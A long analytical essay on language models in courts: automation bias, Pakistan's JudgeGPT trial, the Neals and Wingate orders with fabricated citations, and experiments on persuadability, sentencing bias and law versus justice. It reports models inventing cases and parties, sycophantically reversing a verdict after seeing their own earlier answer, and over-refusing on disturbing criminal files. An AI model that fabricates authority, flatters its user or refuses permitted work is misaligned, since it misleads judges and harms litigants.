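A model can also influence the judge who uses it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. It can lead a judge to adopt a false statement in a draft, or to miss a relevant point that the draft omitted. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong.

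This can happen even to a diligent judge. If the first 40 drafts were accurate, reading the next one closely seems like a poor use of time. Wu cites a 2024 Stanford University study in which AI research tools from two large legal publishers made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. The publishers say the tools have improved significantly since. Better tools will make fewer mistakes, but judges may be more likely to miss each remaining one because they will have less reason to expect it.

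The question a judge asks also matters. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, told Wu that an AI tool can analyse the parties' filings and report whether a claim is supported by good law. He also warns his judges and staff not to let the tool replace their own judgment. That is sound advice, but a judge who has read the tool's answer will find it hard to work out what she would have thought without it.

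Wu reports on a Northwestern University survey, co-authored by Rodriguez, of 112 federal judges. More than 60% had used at least one popular AI tool in their judicial work, and about 22% used AI daily or weekly.

### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

The largest experiment on judges' use of a language model took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant for trial judges. They enrolled 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, from 118 district courts. These judges each decided an average of 115 cases a month, or more than five every working day.

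JudgeGPT is a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, it searches a collection of 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes, selects the ten passages that match best, and adds them to the judge's request. The answer cites the passages in footnotes that the judge can open. The developers instructed it to cite only cases from the collection.

The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups:

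- **JudgeGPT with targeted training** (1,197 judges). They attended six 90-minute evening lectures on using the tool for research, summaries and drafting, and on checking its output.
- **JudgeGPT with general training** (180 judges). They took a course on technology and law that didn't teach them to use the tool.
- **General training only** (182 judges). They took the same general course without access to JudgeGPT.

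The first group was so large because the Federal Judicial Academy, which ran the programme, faced high demand for the tool and the targeted training. Judges in this group logged in about 56 times and submitted about 212 prompts on average. Judges with only the general training logged in about ten times and submitted about 25 prompts, so access alone didn't lead to much use.

#### Effects on output

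Pakistan publishes case numbers by district, not by judge. The researchers therefore calculated the share of each district's judges who had received the tool and targeted training in spring 2024, and compared changes in the number of resolved cases up to the end of that year. They estimated that a district with the median share, around 20%, resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with no such judges. This is a 6.3% increase on an average of about 29,200.

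When the researchers reshuffled the assignments at random 1,000 times, they rarely saw an effect as large as the actual one. Leaving out any one region also made little difference. Judges with the tool did not report working longer hours.

Even so, the effect is surprisingly large. If a fifth of a district's judges produced the whole 6.3% gain, each of them would have had to resolve roughly 30% more cases, using a tool they opened once or twice a week. Some of the gain may have come from the training, or from differences between districts, since judges volunteered for the programme. Comparison with the control group doesn't rule this out, because its judges took their general course in early 2025, after the case figures end. The researchers' estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves the courts about $38.50 depends on the same gain.

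#### Effects on quality

The researchers also looked at appeals to check whether decisions got worse as courts got faster. Districts with more trained judges had fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, but the difference was under 1% and was not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing many outcomes. The safer conclusion is that appeals did not noticeably increase. Other judges in the same district courts heard these appeals. Reversals by the High Courts would be better evidence of whether the decisions were right, but they may take years to appear.

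The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted through the courses. Detection software classified more of the text as AI-generated after judges received the tool. A GPT model then compared earlier and later opinions by the same judge for clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later opinion higher about 59% of the time in the targeted-training group and 42% in the control group. The researchers found no clear change in readability, length or the number of legal arguments, and little evidence that language about gender or religion became more biased.

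A GPT model might simply favor prose that another GPT model has polished. To check, the researchers had two experienced Pakistani lawyers compare a sample of the opinions without knowing which were which. The lawyers' pooled assessment matched the GPT model's choice 70.6% of the time, and the lawyers agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. This makes the quality measure more credible. But comparing two opinions can't show whether either reports the witnesses' evidence correctly, and a judge with automation bias would miss that kind of error.

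#### What the judges asked for

The chat logs come closer to showing whether judges led JudgeGPT or followed it. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already decided on the conclusion or output and asked JudgeGPT to write, edit or format the text. In another fifth, judges delegated more of the substance, for example by asking which decision was right or requesting an order with little input.

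This last group of prompts is worrying because the programme was meant to leave decisions with the judges, and its training covered responsible use. Nobody measured how often the judges adopted the answers, or how often the answers were wrong. A trial could measure how often judges adopt wrong answers by giving them drafts with known errors in invented cases.

The targeted training seems to have reduced open-ended legal questions, which carry a high risk of made-up answers, and increased the share of prompts in which the judge asked the model to carry out a decision she had made. It may therefore have made judges less likely to follow the model, but also encouraged the practice that Liu and Li worry about.

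### The orders of Judges Neals and Wingate

In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained invented material. Wu reports that between them the orders cited nonexistent cases, misdescribed a plaintiff's allegations and attributed false quotations to plaintiffs. Both judges explained themselves in letters after Senator Chuck Grassley asked whether they had used AI.

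Neals had issued his decision in a securities lawsuit. He wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission and without telling anyone, although he banned generative AI for legal research and drafting. The draft reached the public docket before the usual review, according to FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say*. TribLive adds that Neals described the intern's use as research and blamed the release of the draft on "human error". So research from ChatGPT ended up in the decision, but it is unclear how much of the wording ChatGPT wrote.

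Lawyers in a separate case had already tried to cite the decision as precedent and discovered that it was wrong, the researcher Damien Charlotin told The Washington Times (2025). Neals's ban had been verbal, and he has since put it in writing.

Wingate's temporary restraining order was an emergency measure that blocked a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. In his letter, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the case docket. He attributed the errors to a "lapse in human oversight", saying that his chambers had published an early draft without the normal review.

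The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and quoted four phrases that don't appear in the law, as Robinson (2026) recounts in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*. It also cited declarations from four people who, according to the appeals court, may not exist. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. The trial court then removed the order and published a corrected version with the original date.

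In both chambers, a clerk or an intern used the model, not the judge. Even a model designed to serve the judge faithfully would have been taking its instructions from them, and Neals had forbidden what his intern was doing. A different alignment target would not obviously have helped either, since errors such as invented plaintiffs are failures whether the model is meant to serve the law, the judge or the parties.

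### The Fifth Circuit takes the case away

In August 2025, Wingate issued a second, longer-lasting order against the Mississippi law, a preliminary injunction. He found that the law conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. At the hearing, one judge asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations hadn't influenced Wingate's decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

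On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered the chief judge of the district to give the case to another judge. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least", as Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. The court considers reassignment an extraordinary power, but found that the case met both of its tests for using it. Smith also criticised what he considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which vacated the injunction and reassigned the case. The court did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional.

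ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026) explains that the AI errors were in the July restraining order, which came before the injunction. Wingate's letter describes the use of Perplexity for the July order only. The known facts therefore don't support the claim that an appeals court threw out an AI-written injunction. Smith did suggest that the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" had manipulated the law, but this reads as sarcasm, and he relied on Wingate's own account of how the errors arose.

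The corrected July order is in some ways more troubling than the original, whose mistake could be blamed on a draft that nobody had reviewed. Everyone had reason to look for errors after the state complained, yet the corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. The citation remained even though Mississippi Today, a news site, had publicly questioned it that same month. Wingate's letter doesn't explain where the citation came from, so we don't know whether Perplexity invented it.

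Wingate had called the mistakes "clerical" and later explained that he meant a failure to confirm information, not errors in the core legal reasoning or the result. He may be right. A judge who reaches a decision first and has someone else write the reasons can honestly believe that a fake citation made no difference. But an appeals court has only the reasons to go by, and once some of them are invented, it can't easily tell which ones the judge relied on.

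The cases also complicate the argument that an assistant should serve the judge because she answers for the result. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley said that blaming a clerk or intern does not excuse a judge, and compared it to a lawyer blaming a paralegal for a bad brief. But Wingate lost the case to another judge and received no sanction, while lawyers who file invented citations can face fines. The teachers, students and parents who had challenged the law lost their injunction and will have to argue before the new judge. They might have lost it anyway because of the court's other criticisms, but the review of Wingate's mistakes took over a year.

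Mississippi also had government lawyers who read the order closely and kept a copy when the court removed it from public view. Smith wrote that the appeals court was lucky to have that copy. A tenant without a lawyer, facing a two-page ruling that cites an invented decision on late appeals, may not know that anything is wrong.

Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft before he sees it, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it. This should work well against invented cases, because they won't be in the database. It won't catch a real case that fails to support the ruling unless someone, preferably the judge, reads the printout.

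## The parties as the target

A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might wish that the court's language model worked for her instead of for the judge. It has her file and can search case law faster than a law firm can. But a lawyer is valuable largely because he takes his client's side. He stresses the facts that help her, keeps her secrets and leaves her opponent to find the weak points in her case. If the model did this for the tenant while drafting the judgment, it would be unfair to the landlord, and it couldn't do the same for both of them because the judgment has to go against one.

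But the court owes both parties a fair procedure. Each is entitled to a hearing, an answer to their arguments, the same treatment as anyone else in their position, and reasons they can challenge on appeal.

### What a fair procedure requires of a draft

The right to be heard, which lawyers also call *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"), requires more than a chance to speak. *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) explains that the decision-maker must also be open to persuasion, so a judge who made up her mind before reading a landlord's reply has not given him a hearing. The rule also has a practical purpose, since a judge who hears everyone should decide better.

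A drafting model can't affect whether the tenant had enough notice or enough time to speak, but it can still make her hearing unfair afterwards by leaving out something she said or adding something nobody said. Suppose it finds a decision that neither side has mentioned, under which the 14 days start when the tribunal's letter arrives. The decision might save the appeal, but the landlord may be able to prove that the letter was delivered by hand on the day it was signed. The draft should therefore mark the point as new, so that the judge can ask both sides about it before relying on it.

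The duty to answer arguments applies most directly to a draft decision. A sentence like "The court has considered the parties' submissions" could appear in any case and doesn't answer any argument. If the court may extend the tenant's deadline but refuses, the decision should include her hospital stay and the reason it wasn't enough. Otherwise a higher court can't tell whether the judge rejected the point or overlooked it.

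A model's draft can do all this whichever party wins, so the parties' rights determine what a decision has to contain, but not who should win.

### An experiment on persuadability

A judge has to let arguments change her mind without simply siding with the better speaker. Suttle and Lillis tested how language models manage this. They define a model's persuadability as how much its decision depends on who argued the case.

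They used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, because a split suggests a hard case. They borrowed this way of choosing cases from a study of whether models' legal answers are stable. Five appeals came from US federal appeals courts, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and five from the Irish Supreme Court.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote five arguments for each side of every case from the facts alone, and five more after reading a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. Together they wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words each.

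Twenty model configurations acted as judges, some of them the same model set to different amounts of reasoning. In each trial, the judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, written by different advocates, and had to name the winner. Each configuration went through 1,200 trials.

Chance determined which advocate argued for which side. Over many trials, each advocate should therefore get the stronger side about as often as the weaker one, and should win about half the time if the judge model responds only to the case. Pairwise persuadability measures how far the results depart from half:

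p = |m1 − m2| / 2n

Here m1 and m2 are the numbers of trials two advocates won against each other, and n is the number of trials between them. If one wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the difference is 50, and dividing it by 200 gives a score of 0.25. A score of 0 means the two won equally often, and 0.5 means one of them always won. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the stronger advocate's share of wins, 75% in this example.

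All 20 configurations were persuadable to some extent. Their scores, averaged over all pairs of advocates, ranged from 0.08 to 0.2008. Suttle and Lillis report that this means the stronger advocate won about 58% to 71% of trials, although a score of 0.2008 gives 70%. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger won between 63% and just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge model. With the large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as judges, it won about 66% to 79%.

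The lowest scores need some caution because chance can only raise this measure. With about 100 trials for each pair of advocates, a judge that decided by coin toss would average roughly 0.04.

### What a low score can mean

A low score may mean that the model assessed the case independently and kept to its assessment. It can also mean that the model can't distinguish good arguments from bad ones, because a better advocate has no advantage before a judge who picks at random. Suttle and Lillis ran further tests to separate these two explanations.

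When the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 were repeated with the parties and their arguments in reverse order, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge model. Eight configurations consistently leaned towards either the side that came first or the side that came second.

Some of these changes may be random. The researchers checked for this by having the models decide each case several times without any arguments, and the answers were mostly steadier. Repeating identical requests, with the arguments included, would have been a better check, because two good arguments can make a case closer and the answer less stable even when their order stays the same. Neither randomness nor the order of the arguments is a legal reason for a party to lose.

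In another test, the model first decided a case without any arguments, then received GPT-5.1's argument for the side it had ruled against. One version gave it only the facts and that argument, while the other also included its own earlier answer, as a continuing conversation would. The table compares four of the configurations. Its persuadability scores come from trials where the advocates worked from the facts alone.

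| Judge model | Average persuadability | Winner changed when order reversed | Changed sides after a one-sided argument | Changed sides when it also saw its earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.108 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 0.103 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.185 | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.089 | 58% | 82% | 77% |

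A court that chose between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.1 by persuadability score alone would pick the worse judge. GPT-5-nano has the lowest score of the four models, but it was hardly independent. Its verdict changed with the order of the arguments about as often as a random verdict would, and it gave way to most one-sided arguments. GPT-5.1 scored slightly higher but usually kept the same verdict, which suggests it had a position of its own.

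Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed sides five times as often when it could see that it had already answered. Suttle and Lillis link this to sycophancy. A judge who replies to a draft with "But what about the landlord's point?" may therefore reverse the model's conclusion without meaning to. The researchers think the problem largely disappears when the model receives both arguments together, because it then has no single user to agree with. A court that wants a second opinion could start a new conversation and put both sides' arguments in the same request.

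### The party with the weaker lawyer

The one-sided test resembles a case where the landlord's solicitor files a careful argument and the tenant files only her appeal form. Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, switched to the side with the argument in 93% of these trials when it used reasoning. Courts may prefer such models for security because they can run them on their own machines.

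When both sides have an advocate, the effect is smaller but still large. If the stronger advocate wins 79% of the time before a judge model, the parties with the weaker advocate would win 21 of 100 closely balanced appeals instead of 50.

Not all of this is unfair, because lawyers are supposed to make a difference. A judge learns something about the law if she follows a precedent that the landlord's lawyer found and the tenant missed, but not if the lawyer just makes the same points in better prose. Suttle and Lillis looked for signs of both kinds of advantage. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, with one copy given the real lawyers' arguments and the other given only the facts. The copy with the lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight comparisons, taking between 51% and 68% of trials, so legal content makes some difference.

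But the gap between strong and weak advocates barely shrank when all of them had the real lawyers' arguments. Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest. The judge models were apparently influenced by something the graduates didn't consider important. Qwen models also favoured the side that made more points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer, so a lawyer who knew which model the court used could tailor arguments to it.

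Supplying the tenant's missing legal points would therefore probably help her less than one might hope. A court could go further and have its model restate each side's best case, in the same format and at the same length, before proposing an outcome. The landlord might object that he paid for a good lawyer and the court is now giving the tenant one for free. That objection seems weak if the court restates both cases and lets both sides comment on any new point. The more practical worry is that the restatements may favour one side, and the court would have to test for that.

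Human judges also respond to good lawyers, and the experiment didn't include any, so it doesn't show that models are worse in this respect. Suttle and Lillis treat how much influence an advocate should have as a political decision, and they single out the treatment of "less able subjects" as part of it.

### Sentencing the same defendant twice

To test equal treatment, researchers keep the rest of a case the same and change a fact about the people in it that shouldn't matter. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, did this with JudiFair, a set of 177,100 case descriptions they made from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. It covers 65 attributes, including the defendant's gender and savings, the victim's religion, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers left out crimes for which an attribute matters legally, such as occupation in bribery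 cases. They asked 16 models to give a sentence in months and no explanation.

With randomness at its lowest setting, changing one attribute changed the sentence in 7.5% to 59% of judgments, depending on the model. Hu and colleagues call this inconsistency, and call it bias only if the changes tend to go in one direction. Some of the many attributes they tested would seem to matter by chance, so they calculated how many to expect. In 14 of the 15 models tested at this setting, more attributes than that seemed to matter. Fourteen models also made larger errors for some groups than for others, measured against the sentences the real courts gave.

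Most of these effects were small, and models often disagreed about the direction. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave women sentences about 11% longer than men's, while Microsoft's Phi 4 gave them sentences about 3% shorter. Hu and colleagues write that models affected by gender generally treat women more leniently, but their detailed results list at least six models that gave women longer sentences and only three that gave them shorter ones.

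One attribute that JudiFair varied was whether the defendant had a private or a court-appointed lawyer. GLM 4, a Chinese model, gave sentences about 2% shorter to defendants with court-appointed lawyers, but the difference was barely statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the experiment on persuadability, because JudiFair changes only the description of the lawyer and doesn't add any arguments that a better lawyer might have made.

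The models' sentences also differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, so no court should have relied on them anyway. More accurate models tended to show more bias. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models had learned the patterns in real judgments, including the prejudices. Another possible reason is that erratic answers make bias harder to detect. When the researchers made the models' answers more random, they detected bias linked to fewer attributes, but it is also unfair for a defendant's sentence to depend on luck.

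### Victims, doctors and famous companies

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu 2026, a different Liu from the Shenzhen study) describes a much smaller experiment, which gave five models invented stories and averaged ten answers to each version. In one story, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, who returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. The loss has no bearing on the student's character, but people in an earlier study rated victims as more moral, by about half a point on a nine-point scale. For the models, the increase was 0.5 to 1.9 points.

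Prestige usually affected the models less than it had affected people. The models awarded employees about 1.6 to 3 times as much compensation for discrimination when the employer was a prestigious company, compared with 3 times in the human data. Some of this increase might be defensible, since many American courts may consider a defendant's wealth when they set punitive damages, although Liu asked about compensation. When an expert witness came from Ohio State University instead of Yale, the models rated a death sentence as 0.1 to 0.6 points more likely on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 points for people. Four models also sentenced a doctor or a receptionist for stealing from patients. Three gave both almost the same sentence, but DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year more.

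The comparison with people is rough, because the human figures come from separate studies with different stories. Individual awards also varied widely around the averages. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million. This spread matters because a litigant would usually get only one answer, rather than the average of ten that a researcher can take.

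Both studies show that models can react to facts a judge should ignore, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this would harm someone in court. The models gave a number or a rating, not reasons that a judge could read and reject. JudiFair also states facts that no ordinary file contains, such as that the judge is bisexual or has no savings. A model could learn to ignore such statements and still react to a foreign name or a badly spelled letter, so the bias in real cases might be larger or smaller. Most of JudiFair's models date from 2024 and are fairly small. The newer and larger models in that group were no fairer, but this is weak evidence about the ones courts can buy now.

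The method is more useful to a court than the results. Before buying a model, a court can change one detail at a time in some of its own closed files and compare the model's drafts.

### Telling the parties

A party can't object to a slanted summary if she doesn't know a model wrote it. In the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall partly allowed taxpayers' request for documents from the British tax authority and added a postscript about his use of AI. McGurk's *Use of AI in the Tribunal* reports that he used Copilot Chat to summarise documents for the ruling, treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* quotes him as saying, "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this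 material." According to Whittaker's *AI use in the courts*, McNall wanted to be transparent and thought the application suited AI because it was a separate procedural matter that he could decide without a hearing.

The best argument for telling the parties is that they are good at finding mistakes. The tenant knows what she said about the hospital and will notice if a summary leaves it out, while a busy judge may not. A party may also need to know which model the court used to object that its developer has an interest in the case. A judge who has to disclose a summary also has one more reason to check it.

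One argument against disclosure is that judges don't normally tell the parties which clerk summarised the file. If the judge answers for every word, it arguably shouldn't matter what helped her write it. Disclosure could also lead to disputes about software. A landlord who loses might demand every prompt and discarded draft, and the tenant would have to wait, or pay a lawyer, while the court dealt with the demand. Now that ordinary office programs include AI, a broad duty might just add the same uninformative sentence to the end of every judgment.

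The comparison with clerks works well for proofreading, and for a search whose results the judge reads herself. It works less well for a summary that she reads instead of the documents, because a model may confidently state a guess about what a witness meant when a clerk could say he was unsure. The case for disclosure is therefore strongest when a model has summarised evidence or arguments.

McNall's postscript also came too late for the parties to correct a summary before he relied on it, because it came with his decision. If disclosure is meant to let them find mistakes, the court has to show them the summary before it rules. Doing so reveals nothing about the judge's deliberations, because the summary covers only what the two sides told the court. The court needn't hand over the prompts or the judge's draft reasons, since the parties can contest the reasons on appeal once the judge has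 adopted them.

Even this would help some parties more than others. The landlord's lawyer might return a list of corrections the next morning, while the tenant might not realise that a missing sentence about her hospital stay could decide the case. The court could send her the summary and ask plainly whether it leaves out anything important she told them.

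## Justice as the target

A tenant can correct the court's summary, answer every point the landlord raises and still lose her home because she filed a day late. Anyone who finds that wrong may want a model that takes the result into account as well as the procedure. If she filed late because she was in hospital, such a model would count that in her favour even if the statute doesn't mention illness. The idea that a judge should sometimes correct a rule in this way is much older than language models.

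### Equity and mercy

Aristotle made the classic argument for equity in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, but on some matters no general statement is right every time, so lawmakers write for the usual case, knowing that they will sometimes be wrong. In an unusual case, the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if he had known the facts. Aristotle compared this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone. In the *Rhetoric* he gave the example of a man who strikes someone while wearing a ring. The man is guilty under a law against wounding with iron, although the lawmakers did not have rings in mind.

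This kind of equity takes more than sympathy, because the judge has to ask what the lawmaker would have wanted. For the late appeal, the answer is not obvious. The legislature may have forgotten about illness, or it may have considered illness and refused to make an exception so that landlords would not have to wait while courts argued over medical notes. If the same statute allows extensions for other deadlines but not for this one, the second explanation becomes more likely.

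England once had a separate court for equity, run by the Lord Chancellor. Under the ordinary law, a debtor who repaid a loan but forgot to have the written bond cancelled could be made to pay twice. The Chancellor's court could stop the lender from collecting again. Critics complained that this made justice depend on one official's conscience, and the seventeenth-century lawyer John Selden joked that it might as well depend on the length of the Chancellor's foot. Over time the Chancellors developed precedents, and in the 1870s Parliament merged the two systems. A developer who tells a model to be fair may similarly respond to complaints about inconsistency by writing more and more detailed instructions.

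Mercy is different from equity. A tenant who was in hospital can argue that the deadline should not have covered her, while one who forgot the date can only ask the court to spare her a consequence the rule was meant to have. Legal systems usually leave mercy to particular people, such as a head of state who can grant pardons. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat reports that the law professor Frank Pasquale doubts AI belongs in this role, because it cannot appreciate the gravity of something like sentencing. A model could still draft a lenient decision. But mercy seems to get its meaning partly from a person's choice not to use their power over someone, and a judge who signs a lenient draft without thinking hasn't really made that choice.

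### Fuller's cave case

Lon Fuller, who came up with the memorial truck in section 3, had earlier written a famous story about a harsh law, *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949). A landslide traps five men in a cave, and doctors tell them by radio that they will probably starve before rescuers arrive unless they eat one of the group. Whetmore, one of the five, suggests throwing dice to choose who dies, then changes his mind and wants to wait another week. The others throw for him, he loses, and they kill and eat him. After the rescue, a court sentences the four survivors to death under a statute that punishes anyone who "shall wilfully take the life of another".

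Five judges hear the appeal:

- Truepenny upholds the conviction because the statute is clear, and asks the head of government to show mercy.
- Foster would acquit. He argues that the law of ordinary society did not apply in the cave, and that even if it did, the statute's purpose is to deter killing, which it could not have done there. Courts already excuse self-defence, although the statute doesn't mention it.
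- Keen upholds the conviction. He says he would pardon the men if he were head of government, but thinks a judge has no business correcting the legislature.
- Handy would acquit because it is common sense and because about 90% of the public want the men pardoned or given a token punishment.
- Tatting finds good arguments on both sides and withdraws.

The vote is tied, so the conviction stands and the men are to hang.

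Four of the five judges think the men should live, but those four split evenly over whether a court may save them. They mostly disagree about whose job it is to act on that shared judgment, so a model with excellent moral judgment would not have resolved the case. Keen also argues that hard decisions remind people of their responsibility for the law, which is close to the argument from democratic control in section 4.

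Truepenny's solution depends on the head of government granting mercy, and Handy has heard through a relative that this won't happen if the court upholds the conviction. A judge who applies a harsh rule because somebody else can soften it should find out whether anybody will. In the late appeal, there may be nobody who can. Heads of state don't pardon missed deadlines, and only the landlord could easily spare the tenant.

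### Very unjust laws

The strongest case for a model that cares about justice comes from laws far more unjust than one that sets a short deadline. Gustav Radbruch, a German legal philosopher who lost his university post under the Nazis, wrote in 1946 that an unjust statute normally remains binding because people need to rely on the law, but that judges should put justice first once the injustice becomes intolerable. He added that a statute whose makers deliberately betrayed equality was never law.

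Hart objected to this in the 1958 article that introduced the ban on vehicles. He discussed the case of a German woman who reported her husband in 1944 for insulting Hitler. A court sentenced him to death, but he was sent to the front instead. After the war the woman was prosecuted for unlawfully depriving him of his liberty, and she argued that she had acted under the law of the time. Hart believed the postwar court had convicted her by treating the Nazi statute as invalid, but the report he relied on later proved inaccurate. He thought it more honest to admit that the statute had been law, and then either let her go or punish her under an openly retroactive law. He also thought people should be able to say that something is law but too evil to obey.

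Fuller replied that Hart was too quick to call the Nazi system law. Its rulers had used secret and retroactive measures and ignored their own statutes when it suited them. Fuller thought a system that abandons publicity and consistency to that extent loses its claim to be law, regardless of how cruel its aims are.

All three men accepted that some laws are too evil to follow. A serious objection to building a model only to serve enacted law is that it could have drafted the husband's death sentence without difficulty. Hart's approach suggests a model that states the law accurately and raises objections separately, so that the judge knows what she would be refusing to apply. Radbruch's approach is harder to build because somebody has to define "intolerable" and the model has to recognise it. A developer could make mistakes less damaging by having the model decline to draft in such cases instead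 of quietly drafting the opposite result. But models can already be too ready to refuse when a criminal file describes something terrible.

### Nobody appointed the model

Most harsh results are far less extreme, and people disagree about them. The landlord in the late appeal may think justice means getting his flat back after months of unpaid rent. A judge who rejects his view has at least been appointed to decide, must sign her decision, and can be reversed on appeal. A model has no such appointment, and the landlord can't ask it where its view of justice came from.

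Defenders can correctly reply that ignoring justice is a moral choice too, since a model that always dismisses late appeals puts certainty above keeping a home. But if the statute requires dismissal, the legislature made that choice, and voters can hold it responsible. The developer decided only that legislatures should generally make such choices, a moral view that a landlord and a tenant could both accept.

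The reply is much stronger when the court may extend time "in the interests of justice", because a model that ignores justice then also ignores the statute. People also disagree about some cases much more than others. If a tenant missed the deadline because the court had posted her letter to the wrong address, hardly anyone would want to evict her. A model could treat such cases with some confidence and present the others as disputed, if someone has checked that it can distinguish the two.

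### Six experiments on law and justice

Judges routinely weigh rules against fairness, and experiments suggest that models are bad at it. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Its six experiments used short written cases and produced about 50,000 decisions.

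The models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in their reasoning, when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just. People balanced the two. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed people's answers but had very little effect on the models'. An earlier paper, *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025), reports four experiments on whether having to explain a decision makes people less willing to depart from a rule.

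The models became somewhat less strict when prompted either to consider sympathy for the litigants or to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding themselves. The second result suggests that the models had learned something about how judges soften rules but didn't apply it when told to decide the case. Even with these prompts, the models remained far more rigid than people.

A model that rigidly follows the law when told to isn't necessarily malfunctioning, since it is doing what it was told. A person given the same instruction probably takes it to mean "decide as a judge normally would", which leaves some room for fairness. People balance law and justice, but that doesn't show that they do it well, and Katz and Zamir chose cases without a demonstrably correct answer. The experiments do show that a court can't expect these models to balance the two as a person would when given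 only a short instruction.

Some evidence suggests that the word "law" does not fully explain the models' strictness. Katz's research page *AI and the Law* describes contract experiments in which people sometimes gave up their rights, or even shared a loss, when the other side was in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never agreed to share a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as morally right as well as legally correct.

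### What to write in the instructions

A court administration can write one instruction that applies to every judge's request. If models behave as they did in these experiments, a few words in that instruction could decide many cases. The model may leave the tenant's hospital stay out of its reasoning if told to "apply the law", or the deadline if told to "reach a just result". The effect of "apply the law" is less clear when the law itself refers to the interests of justice, and a court should test this before using the instruction.

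Adding "and consider sympathy" might make the drafts less strict, but it could also introduce the bias towards likeable defendants that the war crimes experiment found in judges. Asking the model to predict what local judges would do could likewise reproduce their prejudices.

More specific instructions seem safer. The court could tell the model to check first whether the statute allows an exception. If it does, the model sets out the reason for the delay, its length and its effect on each side, and drafts both outcomes or leaves the choice open. If it doesn't, the model drafts the dismissal and, in a separate note to the judge, describes the hardship and any lawful way of avoiding it. The judge then weighs the considerations herself. This proposal is untested, and somebody would have to write such instructions for evictions, asylum claims, unpaid debts and so on. Whoever lists the relevant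 facts would also be deciding part of what justice means in those cases.

### Tests of newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. GPT-5's perfect score in the car accident experiment suggests that at least one of them is still good at applying rules, but that experiment was not about unfair results. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that subject more closely. It uses 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, each with three judgments written by law professors and practising lawyers. The first gives the court's actual decision, the second applies the statute whatever the circumstances, and the third argues from the story without a proper legal basis. For 128 of the cases, models received the evidence, background, possible statutes and similar precedents, and the researchers recorded which of the three judgments each model's outcome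 was closest to.

| Model | Closest to the court's decision | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the judgment without a legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
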